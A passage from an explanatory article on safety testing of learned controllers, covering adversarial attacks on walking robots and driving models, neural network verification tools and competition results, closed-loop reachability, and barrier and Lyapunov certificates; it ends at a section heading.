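To see whether people could find the same weakness, Shi and colleagues recruited 100 volunteers with a background in robotics and gave each five minutes to topple the simulated robot with joysticks. The volunteers could push it with the same force and also override its sideways and turning commands. Three succeeded, taking an average of 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds. To make the comparison fairer, the team limited an adversary to five changes a second and withheld the joint measurements from it. This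 adversary toppled the robot in 1.4 seconds.

The harder target was the policy that a team had used in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge and that rarely failed in the field. Here the adversary could change three things:

- the commanded speed, by up to 0.5 m/s, and the turning rate, by up to 0.5 radians per second
- the robot's estimate of its own orientation, by up to 3 degrees
- forces on the feet, of up to 15 newtons

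None of these caused a fall alone, but any two together did. The team used only commands and orientation errors on the real robot, an ANYmal, because it could not reproduce the forces accurately. The robot lost its balance on flat ground, as it had in simulation. To protect the hardware, the team stopped the test just before the robot fell. When the team scaled the orientation errors down to 2 degrees, the attack failed both in simulation and on the real robot.

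An error of 3 degrees is realistic. Motion-capture cameras showed that the robot's estimate was sometimes wrong by almost that much on a flat indoor floor, and errors tend to grow on rough or slippery ground. But the adversary coordinated the errors with the commands, and ordinary sensor errors aren't coordinated this way. Shi and colleagues call the risk of such a failure in operation "non-negligible", but they did not estimate its probability. The same method also toppled a conventional controller for another four-legged robot in simulation, so the weakness is not limited to neural networks.

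### Training against the attacks

Attacks can also be used to train the controller. Shi and colleagues continued training the DARPA policy, with the adversary replacing the usual random disturbances in 5% of cases. They then trained new adversaries against the improved policy. The new adversaries failed in simulation and on the real robot, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees and an operator also pushing the robot. The extra training changed the robot's average speed error by less than 0.01 m/s on every terrain they tested.

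One round of retraining may only replace one weakness with another. In an experiment with the simple policy, the team first trained the robot without sideways pushes, and an adversary toppled it by pushing it to the left. After retraining, the robot resisted those pushes, but a second adversary toppled it by pushing it to the right. The robot resisted pushes in both directions only after another round of retraining.

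Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, extended the method to the Unitree G1. Their adversary pays a price for each attack, so it learns to wait for vulnerable moments, such as the step from flat ground onto stairs. In simulation, the policies had these success rates:

| Disturbance in the test | Trained without disturbances | Trained with random disturbances | Trained against the adversary |
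|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 77.3% | 94.4% | 97.4% |
| Learned attack | 0% | 0% | 95.7% |

A policy that succeeded in 94% of random tests failed every time against an adversary. The random and learned disturbances had the same size limits, so the 0% in the middle column comes from the choice and timing of the disturbances.

Training against the adversary also improved the real robot's performance. On stairs, the policy trained with random disturbances succeeded in 9 of 20 attempts, and the one trained against the adversary succeeded in 17 of 20. Across slopes, stairs, gravel, sand and grass combined, successes rose from 64 to 90 out of 100. These results are better evidence than the simulated figures because nobody designed the test surfaces to exploit the policy or tailored the training to those particular surfaces.

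Constant attacks during training were less helpful. They made the walking policy overcautious, and a policy trained under strong attacks performed worse in calm conditions than the one trained with random disturbances.

### Searching for crashes in end-to-end driving

Testing a network that drives from camera images requires a simulator that produces convincing images. Geng, Du and colleagues (2025) built one in *Driving in Corner Case* and used it to test two published end-to-end models, UniAD and VAD, on 500 recorded traffic situations. They first let each model drive through the recorded traffic, then replaced another vehicle's path with one of 32 predicted alternatives, chosen to be plausible, smooth and likely to cause an early collision. The share of situations that UniAD completed fell from 87% to 40%, and VAD's fell from 81% to 41%.

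The generated images may have contributed to these failures. UniAD scored 18.5 for object detection on generated images and 37.9 on real ones. Both sets of drives used generated images, so the hostile traffic caused the drop, but such traffic may be more likely to cause failures when a model detects objects poorly.

A high crash count in simulation can consist largely of crashes that no driver could have prevented. In *Teach-to-Crash*, Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026) had a language model write traffic scenarios for a driving simulator, and a stronger model redirect the search when it stalled. About 91% of the scenarios ended in a collision. The team classed a collision as avoidable if, at some moment in the last two seconds, the car had room to stop or 5 metres of free space to one side. By this rough test, about 60% of the collisions were avoidable. The share was 40% in one setup and 80%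 in the other, which used a different speed policy for the car.

Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues at the University of Stuttgart and Mercedes-Benz built that check into the search in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026). They attacked two end-to-end planners, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive. In a standard test, both had detected the other vehicle in about 96% of their collisions, so the main fault was in planning.

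Producing the video for a single scene takes about 1.4 hours on a graphics processor, too long for a search with thousands of attempts. The team therefore copied each planner's decision layers and gave the copy the positions of nearby vehicles instead of images. An optimizer steered another vehicle towards a collision with the car the copy was driving. A separate program then looked for an escape route that began one second later, and discarded the 15% of attacks that had none. The team turned 50 of the remaining scenes into video and retrained each planner to follow the escape routes.

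| Collision rate in the standard test | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| After retraining on attacks against SparseDrive | 12.2% | 30.8% |
| After retraining on attacks against DiffusionDrive | 15.7% | 19.2% |

Each planner improved most on attacks designed against it, so a library of dangerous scenes from one company's car may be of limited use to another. The planners' ordinary driving hardly changed after retraining, but they still crashed in 12% and 19% of the test scenes. None of the attackers the team trained on were pedestrians or cyclists. The stand-ins also missed about half of the real planners' collisions on ordinary recorded drives.

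Training on more hostile scenes doesn't always help. *RiskStage* (2026) compared different mixtures of ordinary and hostile scenes for three end-to-end models. In an open-loop test, where the models only planned a path through hostile recorded scenes, they collided least after training on hostile scenes alone. But they did best at driving in simulation when 25% or 50% of the training scenes were hostile. Developers who use an open-loop test to choose the mixture could therefore pick the wrong one.

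### Why an unsuccessful search is not a proof

A search may find no failures because the controller is safe or because the search is poor. Warner and colleagues tuned adaptive stress testing on the truck by varying the learning rate, which sets how fast a network's weights change. The adversary caused a crash in 96% of runs at one learning rate and in 3% at half that rate, although the truck's software was the same. Likewise, when Shi and colleagues rewarded an adversary only for lowering the walking policy's reward, the adversary could not make the robot fall.

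There are too many possible disturbances to test them all. A ten-second series of pushes along two axes, changing five times a second, consists of 100 numbers. With only three choices for each number, there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible series. An optimizer can find a failure after trying very few of them if the robustness score falls steadily on the way to that failure. If the score stays high until just before the failure, it can't guide the search. An adversary also tends to settle on one way of causing a failure, so engineers need several searches with different rewards or starting points to find others.

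The search can also find only failures that the simulator can produce. Engineers can try a simulated failure on the real machine, as Shi and colleagues did, and discard it if it doesn't occur, but this check doesn't help with failures the simulator cannot produce. A simulator without school buses would never have revealed Waymo's fault, however long the search. Shi's team did not attack the 208 terrain heights that the DARPA policy receives, so its failed second attack provides no evidence about errors in those heights.

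The 2-degree result for that policy needs the same caution. The team had scaled down an attack designed for 3 degrees, and an adversary trained for 2 degrees might have found another way to topple the robot. The smallest successful attack shows only that the controller's tolerance is no greater than the size of that attack. To show that the tolerance is at least 2 degrees, engineers would need a proof that covers every sequence of errors up to 2 degrees.

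## Proving limits on a network's outputs and on the states a machine can reach

Formal verification covers a whole set of inputs at once, such as every tilt error between −2 and 2 degrees, whereas a search tries cases one at a time. A program calculates limits that the network's output can't exceed for any input in the set. If those limits meet the requirement, so does every output the set can produce, including outputs for inputs nobody thought to test.

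The calculation is simplest for a network on its own. For a machine controlled by a network, the program has to repeat the calculation at every step of the closed loop, and small inaccuracies build up.

### Bounding a network's output

Each neuron in a typical network adds up its inputs, multiplied by weights, and applies a fixed function to the sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

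ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

Take a network with only two such neurons. Its input x measures how far a car is below its target speed, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and its output y is an acceleration command:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5)

The command y is zero while x is negative, rises with x until it reaches 0.5, and then stays there. Suppose engineers want a proof that y never exceeds 0.6. This is clear from the formula here, but the formula for a network with thousands of neurons is too complicated for a person to read, so the proof has to come from a program that uses a method that works for any network.

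The simplest method, interval bound propagation, computes a lower and an upper bound on each neuron's output, layer by layer. Since x lies between −1 and 1, the first neuron's output lies between 0 and 1. The second neuron's input lies between −1.5 and 0.5, so its output lies between 0 and 0.5. Subtracting the second neuron's minimum from the first's maximum gives y ≤ 1. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the 0.6 limit, because it assumes the first neuron can output 1 while the second outputs 0. That can't happen, since both neurons receive the same x.

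Linear bound propagation keeps track of x. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. If a neuron's input z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope α between 0 and 1. In the example, the first neuron's output is at most (x + 1)/2 and the second's is at least α(x − 0.5), so

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − α(x − 0.5)

The right-hand side is a straight line, so its highest point is at one end of the range. It equals 1.5α at x = −1 and 1 − 0.5α at x = 1. A slope of α = 0 gives a limit of 1, no better than before. The best choice, α = 0.5, gives 0.75 at both ends. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid limit, so the program can safely adjust α to tighten the result.

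### Splitting the problem when the bounds are too loose

The limit of 0.75 is still above 0.6 because the program has to approximate neurons whose input can be either positive or negative, which researchers call unstable. If a neuron's input is always positive, its ReLU has no effect, and if the input is always negative, the output is zero, so the program needs no approximation in either case.

Branch-and-bound therefore divides the problem into cases in which fewer neurons are unstable. In the example, one split at x = 0 is enough:

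- For x ≤ 0, both neurons output zero, so y = 0.
- For x ≥ 0, the first neuron outputs exactly x. With α = 1, the second outputs at least x − 0.5, so y ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5.

The two cases cover every input and both satisfy the limit, which completes the proof. In a larger network, the program splits again wherever the bounds are still too loose. It also looks for a real violation in each case, so it ends with a proof, a counterexample or, if time runs out, no answer.

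Each split can double the work, so thirty unstable neurons can produce more than a billion combinations. Verifying a neural network is NP-complete (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, 2025), so no known method is fast in every case. Verification is often much faster than the worst case, because few neurons are unstable when the set of inputs is small. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) examined a driving controller with 500 neurons and found only seven unstable in a first pass.

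### What the tools can prove about a network

The annual competition VNN-COMP compares programs of this kind. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 tools performed on 30 sets of problems. Each problem consists of a network, a set of inputs, a requirement for the output and a time limit, often about 100 seconds. The organisers ran all the tools on cloud computers of equal cost.

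The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to another 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108, and the judges found no wrong answers in its results. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it over two months with Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code.

One entrant used linear bounds without splitting to show how far the basic method goes. It proved 544 properties, just over a quarter of the winner's total, so most of the proofs depend on branch-and-bound and other refinements.

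The winner's results varied widely between sets of problems:

| Problem set | Weights in each network | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classifier for 200 kinds of image | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
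| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The ACAS Xu networks show how much the tools have improved. Each network has 300 neurons and advises pilots on how to turn to avoid another aircraft. The original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems, each within a time limit of under two minutes.

The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard its properties are to prove. The winner proved every property of VGG-16, which has 138 million weights, but left more than a third of the problems unsolved for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Some of the VGG-16 problems allow only one pixel to change, which probably leaves most neurons stable. Transformers also contain operations that are harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU.

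Two sets of problems concern tasks that self-driving cars perform. In the first, a network must still identify a traffic sign correctly when every pixel changes by a small amount. No tool proved this in any of the 45 cases, and the winner found a counterexample in 36. In the second, the winner proved in 66 of 72 cases that a small version of the YOLO object detector would still find an object after small changes to the image.

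Most of these properties apply only to one chosen image and slight variations of it. Proving that a network recognises the stop sign in one photograph, for example, doesn't show that it will recognise the sign in a different one. Even if the network labelled every sign correctly, the car might not stop in time.

### Whether the proofs are correct

The competition's judges rarely know the right answer beforehand. They accept a tool's claim to have found a proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample, so a false claim can go undetected.

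The transformer problems show the weakness of this check. ACT, which finished tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200, while the overall winner reported 123. The problem set's creators had removed most images with easily found counterexamples, and they warn that the set may not expose errors in the tools. ACT may have a better method for transformers, but a bug could have produced the same score, and the judges penalised ten of its results on other problems.

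Another entrant, SobolBox, reports that a property holds when it finds no violation among sampled and optimised inputs. This is falsification, and its developer calls these results "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox still received full marks on two sets of problems. Ladner and colleagues hope that tools will eventually have to output each proof in a form that a separate program can check. Engineers would then have to trust only the checker, which could be much simpler than the tool.

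Rounding is a subtler problem. Most proofs treat a network as a formula with exact numbers, but computers store numbers with limited precision. Suppose a network's exact output never exceeds 0.5, but rounding occasionally produces 0.5000001. One tool can correctly prove that the exact output stays at or below 0.5, while another correctly finds an input for which the computed output is higher.

Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated a requirement only within a fixed tolerance, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. In 2026 the organisers required a counterexample's input to lie exactly within the allowed set, then reran the network on a reference system to check the output. If the output broke the requirement only with an allowed error of 0.0001, the tool still earned full points, but the judges did not mark proofs that the requirement held as wrong.

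The rule appears to have mattered in a set of 50 problems about adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. The judges credited the winner with 34 proofs and two other tools with 17 counterexamples each. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, the judges must have credited both a proof and a counterexample for at least one problem.

For a real controller, engineers can avoid most such disputes by proving a slightly stricter limit than they need. If a command must stay below 0.6, proving that it stays below 0.59 leaves a margin far larger than ordinary rounding errors. The tool's own calculations also introduce rounding errors, which a reliable tool must include in the limits it computes.

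### Closing the loop

Limits on a network's output aren't enough to show whether the machine is safe. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues report on ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition for closed-loop problems. In one task, nine small networks advise a pilot to climb or descend. The pilot's aircraft starts about 130 feet above another and is sinking towards it. The two must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for ten seconds.

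Three tools gave the same results. At an initial descent of 19.5 feet per second, the aircraft keeps its distance even if the pilot always responds with the least helpful acceleration that the advice permits. At 22.5 feet per second, it keeps its distance if the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration, but not if the pilot always chooses the least helpful one. At 25.5 feet per second, it gets too close with either choice. The networks are the same at all three speeds, so no property of the networks alone could distinguish the cases.

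To prove a closed-loop property, a program starts with a box that contains every allowed starting state. It then repeats three steps:

1. Calculate limits on the network's command for all states in the box.
2. Use the equations of motion to calculate limits on the next state, for every state, command and disturbance allowed.
3. Draw a new box around the result and check that it contains no unsafe state.

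The reachable set is the set of states the machine can actually be in at a given time. Each box is an over-approximation of this set, meaning that it contains every reachable state but may also contain states the machine can't reach. If no box contains an unsafe state, the safety property holds for the number of steps calculated. If a box does contain one, the result is inconclusive, because the machine may never reach that state.

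### How the error accumulates

A simple example shows how quickly the surplus can grow. A car stands between 0.8 and 1.2 metres from a wall and approaches it more slowly the closer it gets. Write x for the distance and u for the velocity command, updated every tenth of a second:

x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.1u(t)
u(t) = −ReLU(x(t))

As long as x is positive, u equals −x, and each step multiplies the distance by 0.9. The car therefore never reaches the wall, and the range of possible distances shrinks.

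A program that handles the network and the physics separately gets a different result. It first finds that u lies between −1.2 and −0.8. The shortest next distance then appears to be 0.8 − 0.12 = 0.68 and the longest 1.2 − 0.08 = 1.12. The first figure combines the nearest starting point with the fastest approach, but the car only approaches that fast from the farthest point. The program has lost the link between u and x, and it makes the same mistake at every step:

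| Step | True range (m) | Width | Calculated range without the link (m) | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 to 1.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 to 1.20 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.72 to 1.08 | 0.36 | 0.68 to 1.12 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.65 to 0.97 | 0.32 | 0.57 to 1.05 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.52 to 0.79 | 0.26 | 0.36 to 0.95 | 0.59 |
| 8 | 0.34 to 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.00 to 0.86 | 0.86 |

The true width shrinks by 10% at each step, while the calculated width grows by 10%. At step 9 the calculated range extends to −0.08 metres, which is beyond the wall. The program can then no longer prove that the car avoids a collision, even though the car is safe and the limits on the network's command were exact for each box.

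### Keeping the link between steps

Symbolic methods prevent this by writing each state as an expression in the starting state. In the example, x is positive throughout the first box, so the program can replace u with −x. It obtains x(1) = 0.9x(0), then x(2) = 0.81x(0), and eventually x(8) ≈ 0.43x(0). It inserts the starting range of 0.8 to 1.2 only at the end, which gives the true range of 0.34 to 0.52.

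If some neurons are unstable or the equations of motion are nonlinear, a single expression isn't enough, so the program bounds each state variable with two linear expressions in the starting state and the disturbances, one below the true value and one above it. The gap between them still grows with each approximation, but the program no longer combines a command with a state that could never have produced it.

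Another error comes from the shape of the box. If a machine turns, the set of its possible states may turn too, and an upright box around a tilted shape has empty corners. A square turned by 45 degrees needs an upright box about 1.4 times as wide. If this happens at each of eight steps, the final box is 16 times as wide as the original square, although the square never grew. Some tools avoid this by using shapes that can tilt, but these require more computation.

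Akinwande and colleagues combine several of these ideas in a tool called CLIPPER. It treats the network and the physics at all time steps as a single calculation and encloses the curved parts of both between linear bounds. It starts with ordinary boxes and switches to the slower symbolic method for any step that fails the safety check.

CLIPPER can also apply branch-and-bound in the middle of a run, for example by dividing the states at step 15 and continuing separately from each part. A tool built for networks alone can divide only the starting states. In two experiments with a limit of 96 parts, dividing states mid-run reduced the volume of the final box by factors of 1.4 and 1.7 compared with dividing the starting states alone.

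CLIPPER can also split unstable neurons, but it never did so in the standard closed-loop problems. The controllers were small, so most of the error came from the equations of motion. Better methods for analyzing the network alone may therefore help little with problems like these.

### Results on the standard closed-loop problems

Akinwande and colleagues compared CLIPPER with five other tools on 12 ARCH-COMP problems with 2 to 12 state variables and 10 to 50 control steps. In four of the problems the property turned out to be false, and the team only measured how quickly and tightly each tool could calculate the reachable sets. CLIPPER calculated the sets for all four and proved six of the eight properties that hold. No other tool succeeded on a problem where CLIPPER failed. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, came closest to matching CLIPPER's results. It represents reachable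 sets with shapes that can tilt.

| Problems whose property holds | State variables | Steps | Hidden neurons | CLIPPER | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 100 | 0.5 s | 60 s |
| Cart steadied by a rotating weight | 4 | 20 | 300 | 0.7 s | 2.0 s |
| Controlling the orientation of a rigid body | 6 | 30 | 192 | 3.5 s | no proof |
| Simple car driving to a target | 4 | 50 | 500 | 79 s | 13 s |
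| Robot avoiding an obstacle, set-based training | 4 | 30 | 128 | 106 s | 7.4 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 30 | 128 | 865 s | 265 s |
| Quadrotor reaching a set altitude | 12 | 50 | 192 | no proof | no proof |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | 512 | no proof | no proof |

CLIPPER was much faster than the two older tools most similar to it. For the simple car, those tools took about 66 minutes and four and a half hours. CORA was faster than CLIPPER on the car and the obstacle problems, probably because the reachable sets rotate as the vehicle turns.

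The two obstacle problems differ only in how engineers trained the network. In one, they updated the weights using whole sets of states instead of single states, which made the proof 8 times as fast with CLIPPER and 36 times as fast with CORA. Developers who want a proof may therefore gain as much from training a controller that is easy to verify as from using a better verification tool.

The cruise control problem illustrates what such a proof covers. Two cars are driving at 30 to 32 metres per second, 79 to 100 metres apart, when the one in front starts to slow down. The network controls the rear car and must keep the gap to at least 10 metres plus the distance the rear car travels in 1.4 seconds. CLIPPER proved that it does so for five seconds from every allowed starting state. But the car in front always brakes in the same way, at about 2 metres per second squared, so the proof doesn't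 cover an emergency stop. It also doesn't cover anything after the five seconds, and proofs without a time limit need a different method.

No tool found a proof for the quadrotor problem when Akinwande and colleagues calculated the physics in steps of a tenth of a second. But in the 2025 competition, where the physics was continuous, CORA verified the quadrotor in 30 seconds. CROWN-Reach, a tool related to α,β-CROWN, needed 58 minutes and had to divide the starting states into 1,024 parts. A third tool, JuliaReach, succeeded only after its team narrowed the range of starting positions and speeds by a factor of 100 in each of six variables.

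Spacecraft docking has only four state variables and simple linear physics, yet no tool verified it in either comparison. In CORA's attempt, simulated runs looked stable, but the calculated set of reachable states "explodes over time". JuliaReach's team obtained a proof after halving the range of starting speeds. A large range of starting states can make verification as difficult as a complicated machine can.

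The way a model handles time can determine whether a property is true. One ARCH-COMP problem requires a network to bring a pendulum into a given range of angles within half a second and keep it there for another half-second. Four tools proved that the network does this when the physics is continuous and the controller updates its command 20 times a second. A fifth tool, which modelled the controller as updating continuously, found a violation. Akinwande and colleagues also found one when they calculated the physics in time steps. The network was the same each time, so a proof is only useful if its model of time matches the real machine.

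### How far this is from a walking robot

The controllers in the closed-loop problems receive at most 12 numbers. ANYmal's policy from the DARPA Subterranean Challenge receives 341, and even the blind policy receives 48. Bounding the output of such a network on its own should be feasible, since the tools in VNN-COMP handle networks with far more inputs. Engineers could try to prove, for example, that a small error in the measured tilt never changes a joint target by more than a few degrees. Proving that the robot stays upright is much harder, because it depends on the closed loop.

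One reason is the number of state variables. A four-legged robot with 12 joints can move in 18 independent ways, because its trunk can shift in three directions and turn about three axes, and each joint can bend. Each of these has a position and a speed, which makes 36 state variables, three times as many as the quadrotor has. Splitting the starting range of every variable in two would produce 2³⁶ parts, or about 69 billion.

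Footsteps add a difficulty that the quadrotor doesn't have, because the forces on a leg change abruptly when its foot touches the ground. If a box contains some states in which the foot has landed and others in which it hasn't, the program has to follow both possibilities or use bounds loose enough to cover both. With four feet, there are up to 16 combinations at each time step.

The proofs also cover too little time. At TOCABI's command rate, 50 control steps last 0.4 seconds. A pushed humanoid may still be able to recover by taking a long step at that point, so the proof could end before a fall was certain.

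Akinwande and colleagues mention legged robots as a reason to develop such tools, but none of their test systems has legs. The ARCH-COMP problems closest to walking are about balance. One is a double pendulum, whose two links must balance one on top of the other. CROWN-Reach verified one of the pendulum's controllers in 67 seconds, while JuliaReach took 40 minutes.

That result is weaker than it sounds. The property only requires the angles and speeds to stay within limits for one second, and those limits allow a link to lean 115 degrees from vertical, which is below horizontal. The model also sets gravity to 1 instead of 9.81. A second controller, trained to be more robust, broke the slightly stricter limits that the competition set for it.

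In the other, more realistic balance problem, a network moves a cart to balance a pole about 40 cm long under normal gravity. CORA proved that the pole is almost exactly upright from eight to ten seconds after the start. To prove this, its team had to shrink the range of every starting variable to 40% of the original, which left less than 3% of the starting states by volume. Within this smaller set, the pole starts within about 2.3 degrees of vertical.

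These balance problems have four state variables each. Proving that a learned policy keeps a complete robot upright would go far beyond any result on the standard problems. The tools therefore cannot yet determine whether ANYmal can withstand every sequence of orientation errors up to 2 degrees, which the attacks on the robot left unresolved.

### Verifying a small controller that follows a large planner

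Closed-loop proofs work for controllers with a few hundred neurons at most, but generative planners, networks that produce a path from inputs such as images or written instructions, often have millions of weights. Engineers can avoid part of this problem by leaving the large network out of the proof, as Nath, Yin and Chou (2025) do in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*.

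Their method separates choosing a path from following it. The planner first produces a path, which is simply a list of points p(1), p(2) and so on up to p(K). A second network, with no more than 100 neurons, steers the robot along it. At each step k, this tracking network receives the differences between the robot's state x(k) and the next N points:

e(k) = [p(k+1) − x(k), …, p(k+N) − x(k)]

To prove a path safe, Nath and colleagues treat it as a list of fixed numbers. The calculation can then leave out the planner's millions of weights and include only the tracking network, the robot's physics, a set of starting states and a limit on the disturbances. Linear bound propagation over the whole path gives a box for each step that contains every state the robot could reach. If every box lies in the safe region and the last lies in the target region, the path is safe for every starting state in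 the set and every disturbance within the limit.

The robot doesn't have to be able to follow the path exactly. A generative planner may draw a corner too sharp for the robot, and the tracking network will cut the corner. The proof covers the robot's actual movement, including any such deviation. One tracking network serves all paths, and its training concentrates on correcting small deviations. This also helps the proof, because a controller that keeps pulling the robot back towards the path tends to keep the reachable sets small.

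A robot with only one path would be inflexible, so the team prepares a library. They take many paths from the planner and keep those that pass the check. During operation, the robot chooses among these paths in a way that imitates the planner's choices. When the planner produces an unsafe path, the robot follows a nearby verified one instead. Nath and colleagues applied this method to several types of planner in simulations of ground robots and of a quadcopter with 12 state variables, and to a real wheeled robot.

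The guarantee covers the verified paths but not the planner. It holds only if obstacles have not moved since the check and the robot starts within the verified set of states. A warehouse robot that repeats similar routes between fixed shelves could probably use a library of verified paths. A car in traffic constantly meets new arrangements of vehicles, so it would have to verify new paths while driving and allow for the movements of other road users. It would also need a safe response for when no path passes the check.

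The method is more promising for cars than for walking robots. In a walking robot, it removes a large planner from the proof, but the proof must still cover the smaller network that moves the legs, with 36 state variables and changing foot contacts. A car has simpler physics, and its largest networks are often the ones that interpret the scene and choose a path, which the method also removes from the proof. Those networks would remain unproved, so the proof would not show that the car locates obstacles correctly.

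## Certificates that cover unlimited time

A proof that covers 50 control steps doesn't rule out a collision at step 51. A car that is 3 metres behind a stationary truck at the last step has satisfied the proven property, even if it is going too fast to stop. Calculating more steps helps only for a while, because the boxes around the reachable states tend to grow. Mitsch writes in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* that this growth limits such guarantees in practice to a few seconds at most, which is too short to judge the safety of a flight that lasts hours.

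A certificate is a function that assigns a number to each state, together with a proof that no single step from a safe state can push that number past a threshold. Since each step from a safe state leads to another safe state, a machine that starts in the safe region will remain there for any number of steps, and the guarantee has no time limit.

For the car that slows down as it approaches a wall, the simplest box calculation could no longer rule out a collision at step 9. Using the distance x to the wall as the certificate rules out a collision at every step, because whenever x is positive, the next distance is 0.9x, which is also positive.

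### Barrier functions

A barrier function h is a certificate for safety. It has to meet three conditions, where I is the set of starting states, A the set of unsafe states and α a fixed number between 0 and 1:

- h(x) ≥ 0 for every x in I
- h(x) < 0 for every x in A
- h(x(t+1)) ≥ (1 − α) h(x(t)) whenever h(x(t)) ≥ 0, for every allowed disturbance

At the start, h is at least zero. Whenever h is at least zero at one step, the third condition keeps it at least zero at the next, so it never becomes negative. This proves that the machine never reaches an unsafe state, because h is negative in every unsafe state.

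The third condition lets the machine approach danger, but more slowly the closer it gets. With α = 0.1, h may fall by at most 10% in one step, such as from 10 to 9 or from 1 to 0.9.

For a machine that moves continuously, the third condition becomes dh/dt ≥ −αh, where α can be any positive number. Then e^(αt)h never decreases. This gives h(t) ≥ e^(−αt)h(0), so h stays above zero if it starts above zero.

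### Lyapunov functions

A barrier function can prove that a robot never falls, but not that it straightens up after a push. For that, engineers use a Lyapunov function V, which behaves like the energy of a pendulum with friction. V is zero at the resting state, positive everywhere else, and shrinks at every step:

V(x(t+1)) ≤ (1 − κ) V(x(t))

for some κ between 0 and 1. With κ = 0.1, V drops to about 0.5% of its starting value within 50 steps and keeps falling.

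Engineers can check this only within a limited range of states, such as leans of up to 20 degrees. A robot that starts near the edge of the range might leave it before recovering, and the proof doesn't cover states outside it. The guarantee therefore covers only starting states with V ≤ c, where c is small enough that all such states lie inside the range. In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) also check that no single step from these states jumps out of the range.

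A machine may be safe even if a search for a certificate fails, as *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) notes. One system with only two state variables always settles, but mathematicians have proved that it has no polynomial Lyapunov function valid for all states, so a search limited to polynomials would always fail.

### Training a network to be a certificate

No general recipe produces a certificate for a complicated machine, so researchers often train a neural network to be one. The usual method is a loop:

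1. Sample states from the range and train the network to meet the conditions at those states.
2. Have a solver search the whole range for a state that violates a condition.
3. If the solver finds one, add it to the training data and go back to step 1. If the solver proves that none exists, the certificate is valid.

Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, train a Lyapunov function by minimizing

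V(0)² + average of φ(−V(xᵢ)) + 1.5 × average of φ(dV/dt at xᵢ)

over the sampled states xᵢ. The function φ is close to zero for clearly negative numbers and grows with positive ones. The second term therefore penalizes states where V is negative, and the third penalizes states where V is rising.

Their solver divides the range into regions in which no neuron of the ReLU network switches on or off. Within each region V is linear, so its lowest value lies at a corner, and checking the corners is enough to show that V is positive. The solver uses branch-and-bound to check that V falls. It returns a counterexample from every faulty region instead of stopping at one, which gives the next round of training more counterexamples to learn from.

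Other designs leave less for training to learn. In *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems*, Bechihi and Kapnopoulos (2025) build V from a squared network output plus a quadratic term. This makes V positive whatever the weights are, so training only has to make V decrease.

Li and colleagues warn that the loop often needs a carefully chosen starting point and can produce networks that are hard to verify. They instead include the verifier's bounds in the training score. For a drone moving in a vertical plane, this made the network five times faster to verify. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes a training score that covers whole sets of states, so a score of zero is itself the proof.

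A candidate certificate can come from any source as long as the check is sound. In *LLM2Cert* (2026), language models propose certificates, and a solver or the proof checker Lean verifies them.

### Why samples are not enough

A network can meet the conditions at every sampled state and violate them in between. Samples prove that the conditions hold everywhere only if engineers know how fast the checked quantity can change. If that quantity is at least 0.1 at a sampled state and changes by at most 10 per unit of distance, it must be positive within 0.01 of that state. A fine enough grid then covers every state, but its size grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 grid points per variable, two variables need 10,000 points and six need a trillion.

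Yarbrough and colleagues' results show how small the remaining faults can be. Late in training, one candidate for a system with three state variables violated a condition in only one region, while the finished certificate had almost 11,000 regions. For a two-joint robot arm, an early candidate had violations in 545 regions and a late one in a single region. Yarbrough and colleagues' solver found that last violation in 13 seconds. α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 verification competition, took 53 minutes, and the runner-up did not find it in an hour. A developer who tested the late candidate only on random states could easily have missed the violation and accepted the candidate.

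In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) checked four learned barrier functions for one satellite approaching another. The two smallest passed, in 50 seconds and about four minutes. The deepest failed within about six seconds, and the check of the remaining one gave no answer in two hours.

### The car proof in KeYmaera X

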